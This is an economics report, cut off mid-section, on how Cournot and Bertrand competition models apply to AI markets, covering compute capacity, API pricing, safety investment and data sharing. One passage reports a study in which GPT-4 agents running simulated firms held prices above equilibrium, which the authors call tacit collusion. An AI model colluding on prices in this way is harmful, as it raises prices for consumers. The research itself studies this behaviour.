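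Research can also improve the product. Symeonidis, in *Comparing Cournot and Bertrand Equilibria in a Differentiated Duopoly with Product R&D*, found that research spending, prices and profits are then always higher under Cournot. Buyers can still be better off under Cournot because they get a better product, but his formulas show that the conditions for this are strict. At γ = 0.8, buyers do better under Bertrand however strong the spillovers. At γ = 0.9, if each firm's research improves its rival's product 90% as much as its own, Bertrand firms spend a fifth as much on research as Cournot firms, and their products score a third lower on his measure of quality. Consumer surplus is 15% lower under Bertrand, even though the price is 0.09, compared with 0.34 under Cournot (with no marginal cost).

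All these models assume that research reliably succeeds. In Mukherjee (2005), *Competition, innovation and welfare*, two firms sell identical products, and each has some chance of a breakthrough that lowers its cost. If only one succeeds, it becomes a monopolist under either type of competition. If both succeed or both fail, they earn a profit under Cournot and nothing under Bertrand.

When success is unlikely, a firm that succeeds will probably be the only one. Success then raises a Bertrand firm's profit more, because it would otherwise earn nothing, so Bertrand firms do more research. When success is likely, the rival will probably succeed too. A breakthrough then adds little to a Bertrand firm's profit but still raises a Cournot firm's, so Cournot firms do more research. If the breakthrough eliminates a marginal cost equal to 60% of the highest price anyone would pay, Bertrand and Cournot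 firms do the same amount of research when each firm's chance of success is about 14%.

The ordering can change when research is modelled differently. According to Symeonidis, Delbono and Denicolò found more research under Bertrand than under Cournot when firms race for a patent, and Motta found higher profits under Bertrand when firms compete by offering different levels of quality.

AI firms spend heavily on research, and many of them sell similar products. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove list the ways research spills over, including publications, employees changing firms and watching rivals, all of which are common in AI. The conditions for a reversal of the ordering are therefore plausible in AI, but a reversal also depends on how strong the spillovers are and how likely research is to succeed.

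### Suppliers

Suppose that two firms sell AI models, and that firm 1 also owns the only data centres on which either model can run. Firm 1 charges firm 2 for each unit of computing and competes with it for customers. Fanti and Scrimitore (2017), in *How to compete?*, analyse a market of this form, building on work by Arya and colleagues from 2008. With γ = 0.8 and no other costs, their model gives:

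| | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1's charge for computing | 0.489 | 0.493 |
| Firm 1's price to customers | 0.474 | 0.519 |
| Firm 2's price to customers | 0.555 | 0.554 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.257 | 0.263 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| Total welfare | 0.400 | 0.394 |

Here both firms earn more under Bertrand competition, and buyers are worse off. If firm 1 cuts its price under Bertrand, it takes customers from firm 2 and loses the money firm 2 would have paid it for computing, so it has less reason to cut. Under Cournot, firm 1 takes firm 2's sales as fixed, so it expects no such loss.

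Fanti and Scrimitore also let each firm choose between a price contract and a quantity contract, as Singh and Vives did. With this supply relationship, each firm chooses the price contract whatever the other does.

A cloud company that rents computing to an AI firm while selling its own AI models is partly in firm 1's position. But firm 1 is the only possible supplier in the economic model, so an AI firm that can switch to another cloud company has more protection than firm 2.

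The results are milder if the suppliers don't compete with their customers. Lee, Han and Oh's *Bertrand versus Cournot Competition in a Vertical Duopoly* gives each of two sellers its own supplier. At γ = 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that each supplier earns 0.096 under Bertrand and 0.084 under Cournot, because suppliers charge less under Bertrand but sell much more. Each seller earns 0.039 under Bertrand and 0.050 under Cournot. The suppliers' advantage under Bertrand disappears when γ exceeds about 0.89, and prices to final customers keep the usual order throughout.

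Two AI firms that buy chips from the same company are closer to a 2012 model by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which one monopolist supplies both sellers, whose products are identical but whose costs differ. Fanti and Scrimitore report that in this model, combined profits can be higher under Bertrand than under Cournot.

The supplier can also be a labour union. *The Cournot–Bertrand profit differential* (Correa López and Naylor, 2004) shows that firms can earn more under Bertrand than under Cournot when each bargains over wages with its own union, provided the unions are powerful and care enough about wages.

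### Managers and network effects

Miller and Pazgal describe a case in which the type of competition makes no difference. Each firm's owner hires a manager to choose its price or quantity, and pays the manager according to both the firm's profit and its rival's. The owners choose these pay schemes before the managers compete.

For the two coding assistants with γ = 0.8 and no marginal cost, the price is 0.30 whether managers set prices or quantities. If they set prices, each owner rewards the manager with a dollar for each dollar of the firm's own profit and 67 cents for each dollar of the rival's, which discourages price cuts. If they set quantities, each owner instead deducts 29 cents for each dollar of the rival's profit, which encourages the manager to sell more. Without managers, the price would be 0.167 under Bertrand and 0.357 under Cournot.

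The Cournot and Bertrand outcomes are the same here because each owner can use the pay scheme to make the manager more or less aggressive. If owners could reward managers only for their own firm's profit, the usual difference between the two outcomes would return.

Pay schemes can also combine with network effects, which make a product more or less valuable as more people use it. Fanti and Scrimitore report that Pal (2015) found an exception to the usual profit ranking when firms hire managers and network effects are negative. An online service that slows down as it gets busier has a negative network effect. An AI model that improves as more people use it has a positive one, so Pal's exception doesn't cover it.

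### Experiments with people

All of these exceptions concern equilibria, but real firms may not reach an equilibrium. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, compared the two types of competition in four sets of laboratory experiments, which other economists ran between the early 1960s and the 2000s. People played as firms in markets of two to four sellers, for 15 to 40 rounds. In each market, either all players chose quantities or all chose prices. Some players learned only the total or average of their rivals' choices, while others could also see, or in most cases work out, each rival's choice and profit.

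Suetens and Potters measured collusion by how far the average price moved from the equilibrium price towards the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit. A score of 0 means the equilibrium price, 1 means full collusion, and a negative score means the sellers competed harder than in equilibrium. In the oldest experiments, by Fouraker and Siegel, pairs with limited information scored −0.12 under Cournot and 0.24 under Bertrand. Pairs with more information scored −0.24 and 0.52. Across the four sets of experiments, Bertrand markets had the higher score in every comparison but one.

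A higher score doesn't mean a higher price, because the Bertrand score is measured from a lower equilibrium price. We can work out the average prices from the scores. The table leaves out experiments in which Cournot and Bertrand players faced different demand or costs.

| Experiment | Information about rivals | Cournot score | Bertrand score | Cournot price | Bertrand price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
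| Huck and colleagues, four sellers | Limited | 0.01 | 0.04 | 77 | 44 |
| Huck and colleagues, four sellers | Full | −0.23 | 0.04 | 59 | 44 |
| Davis, four sellers | Full | −0.50 | −0.05 | 57 | 53 |
| Altavilla and colleagues, two sellers | Limited | −1.30 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| Altavilla and colleagues, two sellers | Full | −1.88 | 0.08 | 5.1 | 8.3 |

In the markets with four sellers, prices were still higher under Cournot, as the theory predicts. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, drew the same conclusion from their markets with limited information. Prices were lower under Cournot only in the pairs studied by Altavilla and colleagues, where the Cournot pairs sold far more than the equilibrium amount.

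The samples are small. Each row from Huck and colleagues is based on six Cournot and six Bertrand markets, and each row from Davis on five of each. With limited information, the difference between 0.01 and 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

The pattern in the scores is still surprising, because collusion should be easier under Cournot in most of these markets. In Huck and colleagues' markets, the gain from colluding was 75% of the extra gain from cheating under Cournot, but only 44% under Bertrand. Price-setting sellers had more reason to cheat, yet they competed less hard, relative to their equilibrium, than quantity-setting sellers did.

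One possible reason is that people copy whoever is doing best. In a Cournot market, this is often the seller with the largest output, so copying raises everyone's output and lowers the price. This would explain why the Cournot price in Huck and colleagues' experiment fell from 77 to 59 when players could see each rival's profit. Copying can't explain the differences in markets where players had too little information to tell which rival was doing best.

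Another possible reason is that prices are strategic complements and quantities are strategic substitutes, so rivals have a reason to follow a price rise but not a cut in output. Potters and Suetens (2009) tested this with two-player games in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* and found significantly more cooperation when choices were strategic complements.

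### Experiments with language models

AI agents may behave differently from people. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 run firms in simulated Cournot markets. In each round, an agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its cost. It received its own past choices, costs and profits, and the market's total output and price, but not the demand equation or its opponent's identity.

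Two GPT-4 agents running identical firms kept the price above the Cournot equilibrium in all nine runs of 300 rounds. Average prices over the last 50 rounds ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price. The agents invested close to the best amount but often produced much less than the equilibrium amount, and their profits were usually above the equilibrium level. Pairs of people in Altavilla and colleagues' Cournot markets produced more than the equilibrium amount, although they played for only 20 rounds and under different rules.

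Deshpande and Jacobson call the agents' behaviour tacit collusion, meaning that the firms coordinate without an agreement. They also matched GPT-4 against two simple programs to test whether the agents had failed to find the equilibrium. One program always produced the equilibrium amount, and the other always made the most profitable reply to the previous round. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against each program.

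This makes simple incompetence less likely, but it doesn't prove collusion. An opponent that follows a fixed rule is easier to learn about than one that is still experimenting. An agent punishing a rival for producing more would be stronger evidence of collusion.

With five firms of different sizes, average prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium price. The four largest firms produced less than their equilibrium amounts, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the agents running the two largest firms with the program that always made the most profitable reply, the price fell almost to its equilibrium level.

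Deshpande and Jacobson didn't run a matching Bertrand market, but they cite earlier work by Fish and colleagues in which language models that set prices also kept them above the equilibrium. The two studies used different markets, so they don't show whether AI agents come closer to the monopoly price by choosing quantities or prices. In a Bertrand market, such agents could set prices above the Cournot equilibrium, as Altavilla and colleagues' price-setting pairs did when they had limited information.

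## Which model describes firms that sell AI?

Firms that sell AI look like Bertrand competitors, because they publish prices and their customers decide how much to use. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge developers a fixed price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. Developers pay this price to use a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

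These prices rarely change. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Some models are closed, meaning only the developer and its partners can run them. Weighted by usage, the price of a closed model had a 0.9% chance of changing in any week, or about one change every two years.

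But a Bertrand competitor must also serve everyone who wants to buy at its price, which an AI firm can do only if it has enough computing power.

### Capacity first, prices second

In 1983, David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms can compete on price and still reach the Cournot outcome. In their model, two firms with identical products first choose how much capacity to build, which limits how much each can sell. They then see each other's capacity and set prices at the same time.

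The two firms rent out the same language model and face the demand P = 10 − Q. Suppose each firm must pay for its computing in advance, at $1 per million tokens, and using it later costs nothing. We can solve the game backwards, starting with the prices.

If each firm has paid for enough computing to process 3 trillion tokens a month, both charge $4, because customers then buy exactly 6 trillion. Neither firm gains by undercutting, since it has no more tokens to sell, or by raising its price. A firm that charges $4.50 sells 2.5 trillion tokens, and its revenue falls from $12 million to $11.25 million.

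If each firm had instead paid for 10 trillion tokens, enough for the whole market, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero. Each would lose the $10 million it had spent on computing. Firms that foresee this build less. When firm 2 has a capacity of 3 trillion tokens, firm 1's options include:

| Firm 1's capacity (trillion tokens) | Price | Firm 1's revenue | Firm 1's profit after paying for capacity |
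| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $5.00 | $10m | $8m |
| 3 | $4.00 | $12m | $9m |
| 3.5 | $3.50 | $12.25m | $8.75m |
| 4 | varies | $12.25m on average | $8.25m |
| 6 | varies | $12.25m on average | $6.25m |

When firm 1's capacity is above 3.5 trillion, no pair of prices is stable. With 4 trillion, the firms would have to charge $3 to sell everything, but firm 1 would rather charge $3.50 and leave some of its computers idle. Firm 2 would then raise its price to just below firm 1's, firm 1 would want to undercut it, and so on. In equilibrium, each firm picks its price at random from a range (a mixed strategy). Firm 1's extra capacity adds nothing to its average revenue, so its best choice is 3 trillion, the Cournot quantity, and the same is true for firm 2.

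This argument holds only if capacity is harder to change than prices. If a firm could rent more computing for $1 per million tokens whenever it undercut its rival, its earlier choice of capacity wouldn't limit it, and the price would fall to $1.

### Who gets served when a firm runs out

Kreps and Scheinkman also assume efficient rationing, which means that when the cheaper firm can't serve everyone, its tokens go to the customers who value them most. The other firm then faces total demand at its own price minus the quantity the cheaper firm sells.

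*Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) argues that the outcome is unlikely to be Cournot and tends to be more competitive. Suppose that firm 2 charges $4 and serves customers in random order until it has sold its 3 trillion tokens. Firm 1 is left with half of the demand at that price, including half of the customers who would pay the most. If firm 1 charges $5, it sells 2.5 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion under efficient rationing. Its revenue rises from $12 million to $12.5 million, so $4 is no longer an equilibrium price.

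Under random rationing, a firm can earn more from the customers a cheaper rival turns away. It therefore risks less by building extra capacity, which helps explain why the outcome is more competitive.

The economist Massimo De Francesco cites a 1998 result by Madden that, despite this objection, the Cournot outcome still holds if demand is elastic at every price, meaning that a 1% price rise always reduces total sales by more than 1%. A firm left with a random half of the customers then loses revenue by charging them more. In the token example, a 1% price rise from $4 reduces total sales by only 0.67%, so the condition isn't met.

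It probably fails for AI too, at least in the short run. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one company raises its price for running a model by 1%, it sells about 1.1% fewer tokens. Total sales across all companies must fall by less, because some of its customers switch to competitors.

The objection therefore matters if AI firms ration at random. Usage limits are close to efficient rationing, because customers who reach them have probably used their allowance on their most valuable work. Servers that reject requests at busy times may turn away valuable and trivial work alike, which is closer to random rationing.

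### Capacity when products differ

*Kreps & Scheinkman with Product Differentiation* (Martin, 2019) extends the Cournot result to products that differ. Suppose two firms sell coding assistants with γ = 0.8 and no running costs, and each has capacity for 0.357 units, the Cournot quantity. If firm 1 raises its price, firm 2 cannot serve the customers who leave. Under efficient rationing, firm 1 therefore faces the same residual demand as in the Cournot model, and both firms charge the Cournot price of 0.357.

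The Bertrand price of 0.167 is an equilibrium only if each firm can serve at least 0.556 units, 20% more than the 0.463 units it sells at that price. If firm 2 could serve only 0.463 units, firm 1 could raise its price to 0.315, and its profit would rise from 0.077 to 0.099.

The more alike the products are, the more spare capacity firms need for prices to fall to the Bertrand level. They need capacity 4% above what they sell when γ is 0.5, 50% above when γ is 0.95 and 100% above when the products are identical. So if AI models become more alike while computing stays scarce, prices may not fall to that level.

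Limited capacity can also change the quality that firms choose to offer. In Boccard and Wauthy (2010), *Equilibrium Vertical Differentiation in a Bertrand model with Capacity Precommitment*, two firms choose quality, then capacity, then price. If capacity were unlimited, one firm would offer the best possible quality and the other only four-sevenths of it, to avoid a price war. If the firms can commit to limited capacities and quality costs almost nothing, both offer the best quality, because their limited capacities already keep prices up. The model has many equilibria, though, and in one the firms charge the monopoly price.

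### When demand is uncertain

In Klemperer and Meyer (1986), *Price Competition vs. Quantity Competition*, two firms simultaneously choose either a price or a quantity each. If demand is certain, a firm has no reason to prefer one to the other, because, given its rival's choice, its price determines its quantity and vice versa. Both firms may therefore set prices, both may set quantities, or one may set a price and the other a quantity. In Singh and Vives's model, by contrast, each firm first commits to a type of contract.

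When demand is uncertain, firms can prefer setting prices to setting quantities, or the reverse. Klemperer and Meyer show that the preference depends on how steeply marginal cost rises, how demand varies and the curvature of demand.

Suppose firm 1 in the token example faces the residual demand P = 7 − q1 and a marginal cost of $1, but customers will pay $2 more in good months and $2 less in bad ones. If firm 1 sells 3 trillion tokens every month, the price is $6 in good months and $2 in bad ones. If it charges $4 every month, it sells 5 trillion tokens in good months and 1 trillion in bad ones. Either way, it earns $15 million in good months and $3 million in bad ones, so it is still indifferent between setting a quantity and setting a price.

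Now suppose firm 1 can't process more than 3 trillion tokens. Selling 3 trillion every month still earns $9 million on average. The best fixed price is now $6, which earns $15 million in good months and nothing in bad ones, or $7.5 million on average. The firm does better by choosing a quantity.

The opposite happens if firm 1 has plenty of capacity and only the number of customers varies. Suppose firm 1 gets half its usual number of customers in bad months and one and a half times that number in good months. A price of $4 is best in every month and earns $9 million on average, while the best fixed quantity earns $6.75 million. An AI firm that has spare computing capacity but can't predict how many customers will come should therefore set a price, while one with full data centres may do better to set a quantity.

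### Is computing capacity scarce?

AI firms seem to choose capacity before prices. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD's June 2026 review of competition in AI, lists long development times and a supply that responds slowly to price among the features of the chip market. It also reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. Leading developers launch models every few months and set each model's price at launch, so much of the computing capacity that will run a new model must already be in place or on order by then.

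But firms can have unused capacity even when capacity is slow to build. In the Kreps–Scheinkman model, prices adjust until firms sell all they can produce. The prices of closed models hardly move, even though demand has grown quickly. Developers must therefore have had spare computing capacity, added more as demand grew, or rationed access by some means other than price.

There are some signs of rationing. Demirer and colleagues mention capacity or rate limits on free and experimental versions of models, including early releases of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found that companies hosting open models, which anyone can download and run, tended to process more tokens when their service was slower. They take this as a sign of finite capacity, because heavy use slows a service down. But the estimated effect is small and could easily be chance: a 1% increase in speed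 goes with a 0.07% fall in usage, with a standard error of 0.05.

Usage limits on subscriptions are weaker evidence of a computing shortage than they seem. TSE describes Anthropic plans that cost from $20 to $200 a month and differ mainly in how much computing a subscriber can use. In the theory that TSE's Alex Smolin developed with two co-authors, a firm would sell such plans even if it had plenty of computing, because they make heavy users pay more. Limits that tightened at busy times would be better evidence of a shortage.

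Some firms can get computing power fairly quickly. OpenRouter had listed 27 hosting companies by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the new ones run open models. A small host can probably rent computers from a cloud company within months. But all the hosts together can't rent more than the cloud companies have, and the OECD reports that three companies had 74% of the cloud market in 2023.

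At γ = 0.8, firms need about 20% spare capacity for the Bertrand outcome. Neither Demirer and colleagues nor the OECD measured how full the large AI firms' data centres are, so the evidence doesn't show which model fits.

### How readily do customers switch?

If AI models were commodities, customers would buy the cheapest one that was good enough. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark tests. Yet open models processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something customers value, or customers are less willing to buy open models for reasons such as privacy, brand or support.

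The launch of a new model also shows which models customers treat as substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model released the same month, had gained users without visibly taking them from other models. In these cases, the closest substitute for a new model was the same developer's previous model, or there was no close substitute.

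These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a launch, so they miss slower switching. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 existed in February. The γ for two developers' models may therefore be low over a few weeks and much higher over a year.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since many are start-ups and almost half of recent usage was for programming. But Azure's customers, who are probably more established companies, also seem to concentrate their usage. Just over half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one.

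Competition between companies that host the same open model comes closest to the Bertrand paradox. Fourteen open models have at least ten hosts each, and some have more than 20. The Bertrand model predicts a single price close to cost, but for some models the standard deviation of prices is 1.7 times the average. Differences in speed between hosts may explain part of this variation. In about 14% of cases, a host was more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model.

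Customers also respond surprisingly weakly to price when hosts offer identical models. If a host really lost only 1.1% of its sales for each 1% increase in price, its most profitable price would be about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe when it has twenty rivals. The estimate relies on short-run price changes, and customers may need longer to react. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. Part of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host for the customer partly on price.

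Falling prices are weak evidence for either Cournot or Bertrand competition. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year, but lower costs would reduce prices in both models. At γ = 0.8, a 0.1 fall in both firms' marginal costs lowers the price by 0.064 under Cournot and 0.083 under Bertrand. The entry of new firms also lowers prices in both models. By the OECD's count, the number of developers whose models offer the best performance for their price rose from two to eight in three years.

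To tell whether Cournot or Bertrand fits better, we would need to know firms' markups, and therefore what it costs them to run their AI models. We can't work out those costs from published prices.

### What published models assume

*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) models two AI firms that set prices one after the other. Customers have several kinds of task, and for each task they keep prompting a model until they get a satisfactory answer. The expected cost of an answer is therefore the price per prompt divided by the chance that a prompt succeeds. Customers choose the model with the lower expected cost for each task.

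Suppose firm A moves first and charges 1 cent per prompt. Both firms' models succeed at 90% of translation prompts, but firm A's succeeds at 40% of coding prompts and firm B's at 80%. Firm B can charge up to 2 cents and still win the coding work, but it can charge no more than 1 cent if it wants to win the translation work too. If customers send 100,000 coding prompts and 60,000 translation prompts, firm B earns $2,000 by charging 2 cents and $1,600 by charging 1 cent, so it charges 2 cents and leaves translation to firm A.

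If firm A's model succeeded at only 50% of translation prompts, firm B could win both kinds of work at 1.8 cents and earn $2,880, while firm A would earn nothing. Cutting its price wouldn't help firm A, because firm B would cut its own in proportion. Mahmood proves that the second firm can always win at least one task, and that if the tasks are similar enough, the first may be unable to win any at any price.

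Mahmood's model fits the finding by Demirer and colleagues that no single AI model leads in every use. But it assumes that firms maximise revenue and have no computing costs or capacity limits, and that customers move all of a task to another AI model for the slightest saving. The small market share of cheap open models suggests that many real customers don't switch so readily.

By contrast, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses Cournot competition for firms that build on another company's AI model. One provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The model lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes causes accidents. For example, the chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would then pay a fine or lose some of its reputation.

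More safety training makes accidents rarer. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm adds its own safety data, and the firms then choose their quantities. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost when n is 1. The learning exponent β measures how fast the extra cost falls as n grows.

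Tsoy finds that the competing firms collect more safety data than would maximise their combined profit, because each firm ignores its rivals' losses when it lowers its own cost and takes sales from them. With two firms, γ = 0.8 and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for 29% more safety data than would maximise that profit.

The provider may collect too little data, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to the firms. If it collects more, the firms at first cut back their own collection by the same effective amount. The total rises only once the provider supplies more than the firms would have wanted on their own.

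Firms can collect more data than would maximise the industry's profit but still less than would maximise total welfare. If we set aside the provider's data, two firms always collect less than the welfare-maximising amount, while three firms with γ = 0.8 collect slightly more than that amount. But this measure of welfare excludes any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

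Tsoy's appendices consider unequal costs, liability for the provider and other changes, but the competing firms never set prices. We can check what would happen if they did by using the Bertrand formulas for two firms. Suppose γ is 0.8, costs are close to zero and one firm lowers its cost slightly. For each unit by which its cost falls, profits change by:

| | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
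| Profit of the firm that lowers its cost | +0.425 | +0.375 |
| Rival's profit | −0.170 | −0.220 |
| Combined profit | +0.255 | +0.154 |

In both cases, the firm gains more than the two firms do together, so Tsoy's finding about competing firms still holds. With β = 1, price-setting firms would aim for 6% less safety data than Cournot firms, but still 56% more than the amount that maximises their own combined profit.

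One appendix does discuss price competition, but between providers. Tsoy argues that several providers would undercut one another until none made a profit from its customers, unless something made switching difficult. One possible obstacle is limited computing capacity, which makes adding a customer very expensive. Tsoy expects competition between providers to lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety.

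### The answer for each market

Companies that host open models are close to Bertrand competitors. Other companies can enter with the same model, and hosts change their prices about once every ten weeks on average, weighted by usage. Because hosts charge such different prices for the same model, a γ somewhat below 1 is more realistic than γ = 1, which would mean identical products.

Bertrand competition with differentiated products is the better starting point for closed models that developers use through an API, as long as the firms have spare computing capacity. When their data centres are full, Cournot competition describes the market better, even if list prices stay the same.

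Subscriptions are closer to Bertrand competition, because a firm that is short of computing power can still accept a rival's subscribers by giving everyone a smaller allowance or slower answers. This makes its product worse, which limits how many subscribers it can accept.

Some large customers may negotiate their own prices. In *Bertrand and the long run* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2016), firms offer each customer a personal price, and customers choose independently among the offers. Once the firms have invested, prices fall to the competitive level, but the firms still make a profit. They invest too little, yet the outcome is more competitive than under Cournot. Limited capacity therefore doesn't guarantee Cournot prices when firms negotiate with each customer.

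Cournot competition probably fits the cloud companies that rent out computing better than it fits the AI firms that rent from them. There are few large cloud companies, and each has to invest in data centres before it has anything to rent out.

For firms that use AI to provide some other service, the better model depends on what else they need to grow. Taxi companies still need cars and drivers, so Cournot remains the better fit. A travel agency whose chatbot answers every enquiry may no longer need more staff to serve more customers. Unless flights or hotel rooms are scarce, adopting AI could move the agency from Cournot competition towards Bertrand.

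## How does the type of competition change the decision to share data?

Two taxi companies in the same city each hold records of past trips. If they pool the records, both get a better scheduling model and lower costs. Under either type of competition, each company gains from its own lower costs and loses from its rival's. But under Bertrand competition, where companies set prices, each gains less from its own lower costs because its rival responds by cutting prices too. A company with more data than its rival may therefore agree to share under Cournot competition but refuse under Bertrand.

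Tsoy and Konstantinov derive this result for two firms that choose between sharing nothing and full sharing, in which both train on the two datasets combined. Each firm knows how much data the other has and works out the profit it expects with and without sharing. They share only if both expect a higher profit. The model assumes that the two datasets describe the same kind of customers, and it ignores the cost of training. (Firms can also share part of their data, or pay a reluctant rival to take part. Later sections cover both.)

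We can call the firm with the larger dataset the leader and the firm with the smaller one the laggard.

### How data lowers costs

In the model, a firm that trains on n data points has a marginal cost of

c = a + b / n^β

As before, a is the cost with a perfect model, and b/n^β is the extra cost of an imperfect one. The learning exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for harder learning tasks. Doubling the data cuts the extra cost by half if β is 1, by 29% if β is 1/2 and by 21% if β is 1/3.

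Tsoy and Konstantinov give several reasons for this formula. In their taxi example, a company has to estimate how long an average kilometre takes. If its estimate is too low, it runs short of drivers and has to pay more to attract them. If its estimate is too high, drivers sit idle. Suppose the cost of a mistake grows with the square of the error, and ride times have a variance of 1. The average of n past rides then has an expected squared error of 1/n, so the company's expected cost is a + b/n, and β is 1.

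The same reasoning applies to any firm that knows how its business works but has to estimate some numbers from data, such as an oil company deciding how promising a geologist's report must be before it drills. The typical error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Near the best decision, the loss from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n and β is 1. Under some technical conditions, β is also 1 for a firm that uses data to search directly for the cheapest way to operate.

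The exponent β is lower when mistakes cost the firm in direct proportion to their number. Take a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. By a standard result in learning theory, the gap between its accuracy and the best achievable accuracy is at most of the order of 1/√n. If each lost point of accuracy costs the firm the same amount, β is 1/2. But the result gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a real classifier may learn faster.

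For language models, β seems to be even lower. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls with the amount of training data by the same formula, with an exponent of 1/3. Two earlier fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.28 and 0.37. These exponents describe loss, not a firm's costs, so 1/3 is the right β for a firm only if its extra cost is proportional to the part of the loss that more data could remove.

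### Profits when the firms' costs differ

Without sharing, the leader has lower costs than the laggard, so we need the two equilibria for unequal costs. A firm's best replies are the same as before, with its own cost in place of the common one:

Cournot: q1 = (1 − c1 − γq2) / 2
Bertrand: p1 = (1 + c1 − γ + γp2) / 2

Firm 2's replies have the same form. Substituting them into firm 1's gives firm 1's quantity under Cournot and its markup under Bertrand:

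Cournot: q1 = (2(1 − c1) − γ(1 − c2)) / (4 − γ²)
Bertrand: p1 − c1 = ((2 − γ²)(1 − c1) − γ(1 − c2)) / (4 − γ²)

Firm 1's profit is q1² under Cournot and (p1 − c1)²/(1 − γ²) under Bertrand. Its profit therefore rises exactly when its quantity rises in the first case, and when its markup rises in the second. If full sharing lowers firm 1's cost by D1 and firm 2's cost by D2, firm 1 gains when

Cournot: 2 × D1 > γ × D2
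Bertrand: (2 − γ²) × D1 > γ × D2

The rival's improvement has the same weight, γ, in both tests, but the firm's own improvement has a lower weight under Bertrand. When γ is 0.8, a Cournot firm gains if its rival's cost falls by less than 2.5 times as much as its own. For a Bertrand firm, the limit is 1.7 times. When γ is 0.2, the limits are 10 and 9.8, so the type of competition hardly matters. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 2 under Cournot and 1 under Bertrand.

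The laggard always passes both tests. It has more to learn from the combined data, so its cost falls more than the leader's, and both tests give a firm's own cost reduction more weight than its rival's whenever γ is below 1. Whether the firms share data therefore depends on the leader.

These tests assume that both firms sell something whether or not they share data. Tsoy and Konstantinov ensure this by keeping b small compared with 1 − a, so that a lack of data never drives a firm out of the market.

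Their paper contains two slips that don't affect the results. For a market of m firms, the printed formula for Bertrand profit has the factor 1 + γ(m + 2), where it should have 1 + γ(m − 2). With two firms and γ = 0.8, this makes profits 4.2 times too large both with and without sharing, so the comparison between them still holds. The discussion of the main theorem also links less similar products to a bigger γ, when they have a smaller one.

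*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the Bertrand test from a different model, using the correct profit formula. Two firms set prices, and data makes their products better instead of cheaper to supply. The firms cooperate through federated learning, in which each firm trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model. The test is the same because making a product worth a dollar more to buyers affects profit as much as making it a dollar cheaper to supply.

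Meng and colleagues assume only that each extra piece of data helps less than the one before, so their test doesn't depend on the formula a + b/n^β. In one of their examples, quality rises with the square root of the amount of data. If the leader has 30 units of data and the laggard has 10, sharing improves the laggard's product 3.7 times as much as the leader's. By their test, the leader agrees to share under Bertrand competition only if γ is below 0.48. Under Cournot competition, the threshold would be 0.54. If the leader has 100 units instead, the laggard's product improves 15 times as much as the leader's, and the leader agrees under either type of competition only if γ is below about 0.13.

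### How much data the laggard needs

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that if the products are complements or unrelated (γ ≤ 0), both firms always gain from sharing. If the products are substitutes, a firm gains only if its rival holds more than a certain share of the combined data. This minimum share rises as the products become more alike and as the learning task becomes easier. It is also at least as high under Bertrand competition as under Cournot.

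The ratio of the two datasets is easier to work with. A firm's break-even ratio is the smallest ratio of its rival's dataset to its own at which full sharing raises its profit. When β is 1, the costs fall by

D1 = b × n2 / (n1 × (n1 + n2))
D2 = b × n1 / (n2 × (n1 + n2))

so D2/D1 is (n1/n2)². If the leader has twice as much data as the laggard, the laggard's cost falls four times as much. Putting this into the two tests gives

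Cournot break-even ratio = √(γ/2)
Bertrand break-even ratio = √(γ/(2 − γ²))

For other values of β, we can find the ratio numerically:

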